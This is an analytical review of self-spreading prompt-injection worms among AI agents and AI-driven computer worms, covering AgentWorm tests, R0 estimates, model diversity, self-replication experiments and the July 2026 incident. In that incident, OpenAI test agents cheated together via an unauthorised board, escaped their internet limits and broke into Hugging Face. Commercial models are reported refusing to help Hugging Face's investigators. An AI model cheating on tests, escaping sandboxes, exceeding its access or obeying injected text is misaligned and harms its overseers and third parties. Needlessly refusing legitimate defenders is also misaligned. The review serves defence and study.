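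Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models. Participants controlled one piece of text that an agent would read. They tried to make the agent do something harmful and, in most of the 41 scenarios, to keep its user from noticing. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

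These percentages include participants' failed experiments, so they do not measure the chance that a finished attack works on another copy of the same model. The evidence on transfer between models is mixed. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families, but participants could adapt what had worked on one model before trying it on the next, so these results may overstate transfer. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen, a model anyone can download, but against none of the closed models.

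Parallel exploitation can affect many agents even with a low success rate. If an injection works one time in ten and a million agents read the page that contains it, it misleads about 100,000 of them without any agent having to pass it to another.

### When one agent's output reaches another

For the injection to spread, a misled agent has to include the instruction in output that another agent reads, and the second agent has to follow it and pass it on in turn. A chatbot that only answers its own user has a K of zero, however many copies an attacker misleads. An agent that writes emails, edits shared files or posts in group chats can have a K above zero, and then the attack can pass the test for contagion.

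Agents can also be connected unintentionally. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined public software for testing agents and found that two supposedly separate test environments could exchange data over a default network. Switching off the receiving environment's network stopped the exchange.

Wang and Saxena summarise three early demonstrations from 2024. Morris II, named after the 1988 worm, was a prompt in an email that made AI email assistants leak data and forward the prompt to other assistants. Prompt Infection passed from agent to agent inside one system. Agent Smith used an image instead of text. It reached almost all the agents in a simulation where up to a million of them chatted in pairs.

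Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that some of these earlier attacks spread through shared memory that stored incoming text word for word, so the system around the model copied the text without an agent deciding to repeat it.

### AgentWorm and how far it travelled

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a worm on OpenClaw, carried out on an isolated network. OpenClaw is free software for running agents on one's own machine, and it had more than 40,000 active copies. Each agent reads its files of standing instructions whenever it starts, and many agents exchange messages in shared channels.

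The worm could arrive through a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or a direct message. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the worm's text among its standing instructions, carried out an attached command after a restart, and then included the worm in an ordinary reply. There were 2,250 trials on five models, with up to three attempts per trial.

| Model | Web page | Add-on | Direct message | All routes |
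|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |

The last column slightly understates how well the worm spreads, because an agent can pass the worm on without running the attached command. With Kimi-K2.5, the agent ran the command in 48 percent of trials but passed on the worm in 55 percent.

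Zhang and colleagues then let the worm travel up to five steps along chains of agents. The average chain was 4.8 steps for add-ons, 4.1 for web pages and 3.0 for direct messages. The success rates per step were 96, 86 and 74 percent, respectively.

Direct messages did worst because each agent had to write out the worm's text again, and the wording grew vaguer from one agent to the next. If 74 percent is the share of all attempted steps that succeeded, an average of 3.0 steps implies that nearly all 30 direct-message chains broke before completing the fifth step. At a constant 74 percent, about one chain in five would have completed all five. A single success rate therefore probably overstates how far this version would travel.

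The other two routes avoid the decay, but unlike the direct-message version, which carried everything it needed, they depend on a central source. Infected agents only point others to the attacker's web page or to the add-on, so taking down the page or removing the add-on from the marketplace would stop new infections by that route. Mirai's loader was a similar weak point.

### Three more experiments

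Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested three agent frameworks, which they do not name because the developers were still working on fixes. A single message infected a chain of three agents in each framework, and another chain of three crossed from one framework to another. Nobody had to do anything after the first message. Both models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, complied 100 percent of the time, but the paper's results table omits the number of trials, and both models were old by 2026.

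The decay that limited AgentWorm's direct messages may not be reliable protection. Zha and Wang report that text designed to survive summarising and paraphrasing kept more of its effect than ordinary text.

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied how ideas spread when AI agents persuade one another. They put six agents on a shared programming project, gave one of them a belief and the aim of spreading it, and checked what the others wrote in their memory files. A belief in AI supremacy over humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely.

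When the first agent could reach the group only through one intermediary, the belief usually stopped there. A short warning in its instructions made an agent almost immune. The paper calls the risk "real but currently limited".

Warnings worked much less well against AgentWorm. On four of the models, the strongest of three warnings, which told agents never to change their own settings at a stranger's request, reduced the worm's success rate from 65 to 37 percent. This is probably because AgentWorm inserts its text into the file that holds the agent's own instructions. The warning is in the same file, and the model has no basis for ranking one above the other.

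Wu and colleagues measured a single step, in which one agent takes over another's unfinished work. On 20 ordinary tasks, agents running each of four models did something prohibited at most once. When they inherited a harmful job already under way, they carried out the prohibited action in 40 to 95 percent of cases. A direct request for the same action succeeded less often, in 10 to 90 percent of cases. A model can therefore behave well in ordinary tests and still be easy to infect. Wu and colleagues ran each case only once and say they have not shown an outbreak over several steps.

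### Three values of R0 for one worm

Zhang and colleagues project what AgentWorm would do among 40,000 agents. They assume that each infected agent contacts five others per "interaction cycle", and multiply this by the measured success rates:

5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5

5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5

The paper calls these results R0, but elsewhere it gives R0 values from 21 to 32. The difference arises mostly because the smaller numbers count new infections in one cycle, which makes them values of K, while the larger ones also account for how long an agent stays infected. The paper assumes that owners clean 5 percent of infected agents per cycle, so an infection lasts about 20 cycles.

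Dividing 4.2 by 0.05 would give 84, not 32. The paper's figure is lower because it first converts both rates for use in a continuous equation. If every infected agent adds 4.2 more in a cycle, the total grows 5.2-fold, which is a continuous growth rate of ln(5.2), or 1.65. The removal rate becomes −ln(0.95), or 0.051, and

1.65 / 0.051 ≈ 32

This ratio is correct for the paper's equation, but it is not the number of agents that one agent infects before its owner cleans it.

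| What the number counts | Minimax-M2.5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New infections per infected agent in one cycle | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Continuous growth rate divided by removal rate | 32 | 21 |
| New infections per infected agent before removal | about 80 | about 40 |

The choice matters when R0 is used in a formula. In the Kephart and White model, where cleaned hosts can be reinfected, the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R0. R0 values of 32 and 21 give 97 and 95 percent, which are the paper's results. Values of 4.2 and 2.0 would wrongly give 76 and 50 percent.

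### Testing the five contacts

The number five is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured how many other agents a typical OpenClaw agent talks to. Many may talk to none. Wang and Saxena calculate the chance of an outbreak for different numbers of readers, using success rates of 10.7 to 92.6 percent from tests of whether models follow injected text. At 10.7 percent, one compromised agent has a 14 percent chance of starting a lasting outbreak if ten agents read its messages, and an 85 percent chance if twenty do. These chances may be too high, because an agent that follows an injection does not necessarily pass it on.

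The projection also depends on its assumption of random mixing, in which an infected agent meets five agents from the whole population in every cycle and can reach 100 in 20 cycles. Real agents presumably communicate mostly with the same contacts and groups. If each agent has five fixed contacts, it can infect at most five others, so R0 cannot be 32 or 80.

In the extreme case, the 40,000 agents would belong to about 6,700 separate groups of six. Each agent would still have five contacts and K would still be 4.2 at the start, but an outbreak that began in one group could infect only six agents. Real groups overlap, and a large public channel would act as a hub, so the actual spread would be between this case and random mixing.

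Repeated attempts on the same contact may not help the worm much either. With GLM-5, the first attempt succeeded 48 percent of the time. If each attempt had the same independent chance, the success rate after three attempts would have been 86 percent. It was 56 percent, so an agent that resisted the first attempt usually resisted the next two as well.

### Testing the removal rate

The 5 percent removal rate is also an assumption, meant to represent occasional checks by owners. Some evidence supports a low rate. In all 90 trials, the worm's text was still in the agent's instructions after five restarts, whereas a single restart removed Code Red or Slammer. Owners may also not notice an infection, since many of the successful attacks in the competition left no sign in the agent's answer. But when a worm posts itself in group chats, people there can see it, and Zhang and colleagues expect real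 outbreaks to be slower than their tests partly for this reason.

If owners cleaned half of the infected agents in every cycle, the projection would still have between 37 and 58 percent infected, depending on the model. The worm dies out only if each agent also has just one contact per cycle and cleaning can reach agents infected in that same cycle. At the average success rate of 63 percent, 100 infected agents become 163, and cleaning half of them leaves about 82. If cleaning can reach only the original 100, 113 remain and the worm keeps growing.

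The projection gives no speed because the paper does not give the length of a cycle. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of cycles. In one passage, a population of Minimax-M2.5 agents is nearly saturated after about five cycles, while in another, 40,000 agents are near their final level after seven or eight. Seven or eight is the better figure, because growing 5.2-fold per cycle from one agent gives only 3,800 after five cycles. Zha and Wang found that speed depended mainly on how often an agent checks for work, which owners can set to minutes or hours.

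The experiments support the claim that K can be well above zero among agents that communicate with many others and use default settings, but they are not enough to estimate R0 for the 40,000 agents in use.

### Does it help to mix models?

The argument for using diverse software against ordinary worms is that an exploit for one program fails completely against another. Researchers disagree about whether this applies to language models. Wang and Saxena argue that an agent worm exploits instruction-following, the feature that makes agents useful, so no patch can remove the weakness. They cite a study in which attackers who adapted to 12 published defences got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Zha and Wang attribute the weakness to the way agents save text and read it back, regardless of which model they use. If either view is right, an organisation gains little from running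 several different models.

But the models tested differed widely in vulnerability. Three of the six models that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested were immune to the harmful belief, and AgentWorm's success rate was twice as high on one model as on another. The size of the difference also depended on the route of attack. Direct messages succeeded 31 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the model, while add-ons succeeded 87 to 91 percent of the time on four of the five models. Mixing models therefore helps more against a worm that has to persuade each agent than against one that arrives in an add-on the agent already trusts.

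Wu and colleagues give a way to calculate R0 for a mixed population, using a matrix with an entry for each pair of model families. Each entry is the number of messages that an infected agent of one family sends to the other before removal, multiplied by the chance that the recipient adopts the instruction. R0 is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, as in the earlier threshold for networks.

Suppose an infected agent sends five messages before removal, and the attacker's text works 80 percent of the time on the family it was written for and 30 percent on any other. If all agents belong to the same family, R0 is 4. With two equally common families, the table is

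| Messages to | From family A | From family B |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 2.5 × 0.8 = 2 | 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 |
| Family B | 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 | 2.5 × 0.8 = 2 |

and R0 is 2.75. (This assumes that each family passes on a version suited to itself.) With ten families it is 1.75, and with any number it stays above 5 × 0.3, or 1.5. Diversity slows this worm but cannot stop it, as with software variants that share some of their flaws.

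If an attack's success depends only on the recipient's model, mixing models averages their rates. K would be 3.1 per cycle if all five models in the AgentWorm tests were equally common, and 2.0 if every agent ran Kimi-K2.5. Running the most resistant model everywhere is the best choice against a known attack. The argument for variety is that this model may be especially vulnerable to the next attack.

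In Wang and Saxena's simulated stock market, where agents do not infect one another, mixing AI models made little difference when the models shared a flaw but helped when they behaved differently. All three models tested sold everything after one fake headline. The headline crashed the market in 93 percent of runs when 200 agents used one model, and in 92 percent when the three models were mixed. The models differed in how they reacted to falling prices. In a separate simulated crash, 400 agents using a model that sells when prices fall deepened the drop from 9.2 to 17.3 percent, while a mix of models deepened it only to 12.8 percent.

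Varying the agents' instructions had a larger effect on the headline crashes. When the same model played five kinds of investor, 200 agents crashed the market in only 4 percent of runs, but 400 agents still crashed it in every run.

Agents also share the settings of the software around the model. OpenClaw has an optional sandbox that keeps an agent from permanently changing its own files, and it reduced AgentWorm's success rate to zero on all four models tested. Zhang and colleagues checked the published configurations of 50 installations, and none had the sandbox switched on. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but turning the sandbox on by default would probably do more to stop worms than mixing models would, much as turning the firewall on by default helped protect Windows XP.

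### Repairing a hosted model

A company that hosts a model can change it for all its customers at once. For example, OpenAI shipped a retrained model and stronger safeguards for the agent in its Atlas browser after automated tests found a new class of prompt injections. It has since made an automated attacker, GPT-Red, part of its model training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer failures on its hardest test of direct prompt injection.

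A central repair works like an automatic update that nobody can postpone, so it can reduce the success rate everywhere within hours. It may not reduce the rate to zero, however. If AgentWorm's success rate fell sixfold, K would drop from 4.2 to 0.7 per cycle. Under random mixing, an agent that stayed infected for 20 cycles would still infect about 14 others, so owners would also have to clean agents faster or limit the agents' contacts.

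Changing the model does not remove the worm from the agents' files either. A repaired model may be less likely to accept the worm from a stranger but may still follow a copy already saved among its owner's instructions. The company that hosts the model cannot fix those files or the OpenClaw software, because both are on the owner's machine.

Developers cannot change a model that people have already downloaded. Each owner has to replace the file, and some will keep the old one for years, as some people kept installing Windows from discs that lacked the patch for Blaster. Attackers, who can study the model on their own computers, can still exploit the flaw in those old copies. A faulty change to a hosted model, however, reaches every customer as quickly as a repair does, but does not affect downloaded copies.

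### Agents that found one another

The closest thing to a field report of a self-replicating prompt comes from OpenAI's own tests. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red found prompt injections that agents in a simulation copied into their own emails and files. OpenAI disclosed this in September 2026. It saw no effect outside the simulation and said it would train future models against such copying.

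However, behaviour has spread among real agents without an attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a difficult hacking test, each supposed to work alone. According to Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) puts the traffic at more than 70,000 messages and files. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes a separate episode in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names on a German wiki over six weeks.

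The July incident was partly contagious, since agents posted methods that others then used. But it was not a worm in the usual sense, because no fixed text copied itself from agent to agent. It is unclear how the agents came to use the same board. Wu and colleagues list several possibilities, including an unnoticed channel between the sandboxes, something in the tasks all the agents were given, and independent discovery. Agents running similar models on the same test might well each think of using the board. Their arrival there would then be a parallel failure, even if the cheating later spread by contagion.

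The times when agents joined could help distinguish these explanations. Recruitment would have made arrivals speed up as the board filled, while under independent discovery they would have followed the number of agents running at the time.

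## Worms driven by AI models on mixed networks, 2025 to 2026

The prompts in the AgentWorm tests spread only among AI agents. An AI model can also drive a worm that attacks ordinary computers, including ones that run no AI. Such an adaptive worm examines each host and devises an attack to suit it, so it can spread among hosts with different flaws. In 2026 a team led by University of Toronto researchers tested one on an isolated network. It entered most of the hosts even though they ran many different systems, but this took days, compared with minutes for Slammer.

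### Why variety gives less protection

Like Nimda, an adaptive worm can reach more hosts than any one flaw affects, but its author does not have to choose its attacks in advance. Its reach depends on how many hosts have any weakness that the model can find and use.

In the earlier diversity example, dividing hosts equally among five variants cut the number of others that each infected host infects from 4 to 0.8. If an adaptive worm made as many attempts and could enter 60 percent of hosts, whatever they ran, each infected host would infect 2.4 others, however many variants there were. Owners could still stop the worm by fixing weaknesses. If only 20 percent of hosts had a weakness the worm could use, the number would fall to 0.8.

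### Fifteen runs on a network of 33 hosts

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype worm that ran for seven days at a time without human help. Its 33 targets were virtual machines standing in for servers, workstations and household devices, and they ran various versions of Linux and Windows Server. The researchers had planted at least one weakness on every host. Some weaknesses were published software flaws, including the one that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited, and others were mistakes such as default passwords.

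| Average over 15 runs | Hosts | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm identified the planted weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Worm gained administrator control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Worm started a copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper mistakenly gives 73.8 percent as the share of the network that the worm exploited. That figure is the share of identified weaknesses that the worm exploited (23.1 of 31.3). The paper's figure for copies, 61.8 percent, is a share of all 33 hosts.

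Copies of the worm made further copies, for an average of about five generations and a maximum of seven, so the infection spread from host to host rather than from one machine attacking all the others. The researchers checked each host directly instead of relying on the worm's records, because copies sometimes changed their own code after a failure.

Individual exploitation attempts succeeded 44 percent of the time. In two-thirds of the failures, the worm chose a suitable attack but carried it out incorrectly. Other copies then tried again. If each attempt had an independent 44 percent chance of success, two attempts on a host would succeed at least once 69 percent of the time, close to the 70 percent of hosts that the worm took over in a week. The match is partly luck, since some hosts fell quickly and others resisted many attempts.

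Every copy of the worm used the same AI model, so the worm itself was homogeneous. The model's success rate was 63 percent against flaws in network services and between 34 and 49 percent against web applications and Windows. A host that was hard for one copy to infect was probably hard for the others too. Running varied systems may still protect some hosts from a particular worm, but which hosts depends on the weaknesses of its model, and a better model could remove the protection.

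Three additional hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. With access to the public advisories, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Two of the three flaws only let someone who is already on a machine gain more control over it, and these account for 28 of the successes, which makes the overall result weaker evidence that the worm can enter machines through new flaws. Against the third flaw, in a program called Marimo, the worm succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts.

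### Five days to reach half the network

The prototype took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of queries to the AI model. In the logistic model, a worm that starts on one host and reaches half of 33 hosts in five days has a K of about 0.7 per day. Slammer's K was about 10,000 times as high.

The logistic model does not fit well, however. It predicts growth that speeds up at first, but the number of infected hosts rose in a straight line and then levelled off. One possible reason is a limited supply of GPUs, the processors that run AI models. The researchers had 30 of them and ran several copies of the network at once, so in the main experiments every copy of the worm sent its queries to a shared pool. If the pool was busy, an extra copy would have added little to the worm's spread, much as a second Slammer server added little on a full Internet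 link. Guan and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they warn that the pool may have made the worm faster than one that started with a single GPU.

The shape of the growth curve greatly affects how long a worm would take to spread through a larger network. With K at 0.7 per day, it would reach half of 100,000 vulnerable hosts in about 17 days. At a constant 3.3 hosts a day, the prototype's early pace, it would take more than 40 years. A real worm would fall between these two estimates because it would gain computing power as it spread, but only from hosts with a suitable GPU.

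Only five of the 33 hosts represented machines with GPUs. In the intended design, copies on the other machines send their queries to an infected GPU machine. If defenders cut off all the infected GPU machines, the remaining copies would have no model to query. The main experiments could not test this because the researchers' pool was always available. Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure because surviving copies carry on when defenders remove others, but this seems too strong given the reliance on GPU machines. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm installed the model and started a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

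### A network with no defences

The test network, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case, had no antivirus software, intrusion detection or active firewalls, and every host could reach every other. Every host also had a planted weakness, so the 62 percent figure measures how often the worm spread to vulnerable hosts. To estimate its own risk, a company would also need to know what share of its hosts are vulnerable. If one host in ten had a usable weakness, the same worm would reach about 6 percent of the network. It would also spread at least ten times more slowly, because it would spend most of its time attacking machines it could not enter.

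The worm's low speed gives defenders a chance to contain it. With K at 0.7 per day, they could keep R0 below 1 by removing infected hosts within about a day and a half on average, compared with 12 seconds for Slammer. The prototype would be easier to remove than an attacker's worm, because the researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding and its network activity followed recognisable patterns. But patching the flaw that the worm used on a host may leave another that the next copy can exploit.

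### Copying the model as well

Researchers had already been testing whether AI systems could copy themselves. Black, Stickland and colleagues created RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks such as obtaining computing resources and installing a copy on them. The five leading models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat, but succeeded at many parts of self-replication. Pan and co-authors also tested self-replication in a March 2025 study. Guan and colleagues point out that such studies did not require a system to break into a varied network to spread.

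In May 2026 the research group Palisade published tests in which an agent had to hack another computer, copy a model to it and start a working replica. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, within 12 months the success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent for Anthropic's models and from 0 to 33 percent for OpenAI's. Qwen 3.6-27B, which anyone can download, also reached 33 percent, so an attacker could run such a model without a company's permission.

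These percentages measure how often an agent finished the task under favourable conditions. Live in the Future, a commentary site, notes that the targets were deliberately vulnerable and had GPUs, and that Palisade had told the agents to replicate. The rise over time is more informative than the 81 percent, because it is hard to say how many real computers resemble the targets.

### Fifteen TV boxes and eight emulated devices

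Most GPUs powerful enough to run a large model are in data centres, where their owners can find them and switch them off. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments on whether cheap household devices could be used instead.

In one experiment, the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across all of them because no single box had enough memory for it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that the model produced less than half a token, or word fragment, per second. At half a token per second, a page-long reply of 500 tokens takes about 17 minutes, and 200 such replies take more than two days. This is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's expectation that the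 number of infected devices would double only every few days.

The other experiment tested spread on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, rather than on the TV boxes. A worm on one computer had to find the others and set up a working model on each. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that only one downloadable model, GLM-5.2, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 is larger than the model on the TV boxes. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

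The model that ran on the boxes had not been shown to spread, and a different model spread on emulated devices. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Two of their results make this more plausible. A model with only 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware, and when small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at the setup task rose from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent.

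Guan and colleagues had already done what Anthropic's small models could not, but with the help of software they had written to handle much of the copying. They added it because the model kept making errors when it had to do everything itself. With that software, copying succeeded on 88 percent of the hosts that the worm had taken over. The model fitted on one GPU, although that GPU was far more powerful than a TV box. A small model's abilities therefore depend heavily on the program around it, and testing the model alone may understate the danger.

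### What the sceptics say

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system project Rocky Linux, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed," according to Nolan. He objected that Anthropic's own software had started the AI programs, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login.

His first two points count against the idea that a model would start spreading on its own. They matter less for deliberate misuse, since a criminal would also start the program and tell it to spread. The missing login matters in both cases, because gaining access is usually the hard part. But many household devices are nearly as open. Mirai needed only factory passwords to get in, and the Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million devices, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes.

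The model's size is a more serious obstacle. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model with 26 billion parameters takes up 13 gigabytes, more than 30 million times as much as Slammer. Internet providers could notice such large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate, as Stanciuc reports, and could isolate the customers involved. A worm could avoid some of this traffic by having each victim download the model from a public website, but the website would then be a central weak point, like Mirai's loader, because its operator could block the downloads.

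Cheap devices also provide little computing power. A network the size of Kimwolf would have about as much as 40 high-end Nvidia chips, or one chip for every 50,000 devices. A worm on such a network would be slow and conspicuous. It could still be hard to remove, because nobody could switch it off centrally and many owners would not know that their TV box was infected.

### Did anything replicate at Hugging Face?

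The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke into real servers rather than a test network. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes how the agents escaped the limits on their Internet access, found login details left exposed online, and combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private collections of code. They were looking for material that would help them with the hacking test they had been set.

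No public account of the attack on Hugging Face seems to describe an AI model copying itself onto the company's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before anybody had traced the attack to OpenAI, mentions "self-migrating command-and-control", which could suggest a worm. OpenAI's later account suggests that an agent instead placed a small program on the compromised servers to fetch commands and send back the results, while the agents directed the attack from elsewhere.

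The numbers also look unlike those of a worm. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack and ran code on 41 servers. The agents came from OpenAI's own tests, not from the captured servers. The servers all did the same job in the same service, so in this part of the attack the agents were largely exploiting uniform hosts in parallel. There was some contagion too, as login details taken from one machine gave access to others.

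The attack could have spread further. Inside OpenAI, agents replaced a trusted software package in a shared store with one they controlled, so later test machines might have run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and data that its users download. If the agents had altered those, users might have installed the malicious files themselves, as in the Shai-Hulud outbreaks.

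### Is a rare exploit still necessary?

Halstead and Righetti see the need for exploits as the main obstacle to a highly destructive worm. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters, with 17 to 21 people in each round. Respondents considered a scenario in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop a powerful exploit for widely used software within three months. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage during 2026 was roughly three times as high in this scenario as without further progress in AI. Expected damage was two to five times as high, at tens of billions of dollars a year.

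The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected 2029. Halstead and Righetti later considered both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos was much better at developing exploits than the models available during the survey. They did not think their scenario had come true, since nobody had released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. Because the survey had so few respondents, its damage estimates indicate the order of magnitude at best.

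The experiment by Guan and colleagues concerns a different kind of outbreak from the work that describes a bottleneck, so the two need not conflict, even though the worm in the experiment used no previously unknown flaws. Inside a poorly protected company network, a worm that spreads slowly may find an old flaw or a reused password on one machine after another. To spread across the Internet as WannaCry did, a worm has to get past firewalls and find many exposed hosts that it can enter quickly. A single exploit for common software is still far better for that.

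An attacker could also use AI only to develop that exploit and then release an ordinary worm. Such a worm would not carry a model, leave 13-gigabyte files or wait for replies from a GPU. It would spread only among hosts that shared the flaw, so software diversity would protect against it as well as it did against earlier worms.

### Finding the weaknesses first

Defenders can use the same models to search their own networks for weaknesses. Guan and colleagues propose AI-assisted tests that do this before an attacker does, along with automatic checks that a patch works. They say their prototype can exploit a newly published flaw within hours, so finding a weakness helps little if the repair waits for a monthly update. They report no trial of AI-assisted patching.

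Defending a single host is harder than attacking it, because a worm needs only one weakness and the defender has to find them all. The prototype correctly identified weaknesses in 82 percent of attempts. If a defender's tool did equally well on a host with three independent weaknesses, it would find all three only 55 percent of the time. A second search would raise this to about 91 percent if the tool was no more likely to miss a weakness it had missed before. Unlike a worm, however, defenders can examine configurations and passwords from the inside and can start before any attack.

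Some of the planted weaknesses, such as default passwords and exposed services, had no patch. An owner has to change the password or close the service, and somebody has to check that the change does not break anything else. Dividing a network into separate parts does not require knowing about particular flaws, and Guan and colleagues expect that even basic divisions would have greatly limited their worm.

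Hugging Face's experience provides some practical evidence that AI can speed up the response to an attack. An AI system that sorts security alerts helped the company notice the intrusion, and AI agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The same model later spread across Anthropic's eight emulated devices.

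Access to capable models could therefore matter to defenders as much as to attackers. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about giving trusted defenders unrestricted models four months before anyone else could download them. The median respondent thought this would reduce the risk from worms, but several doubted that four months would be long enough.
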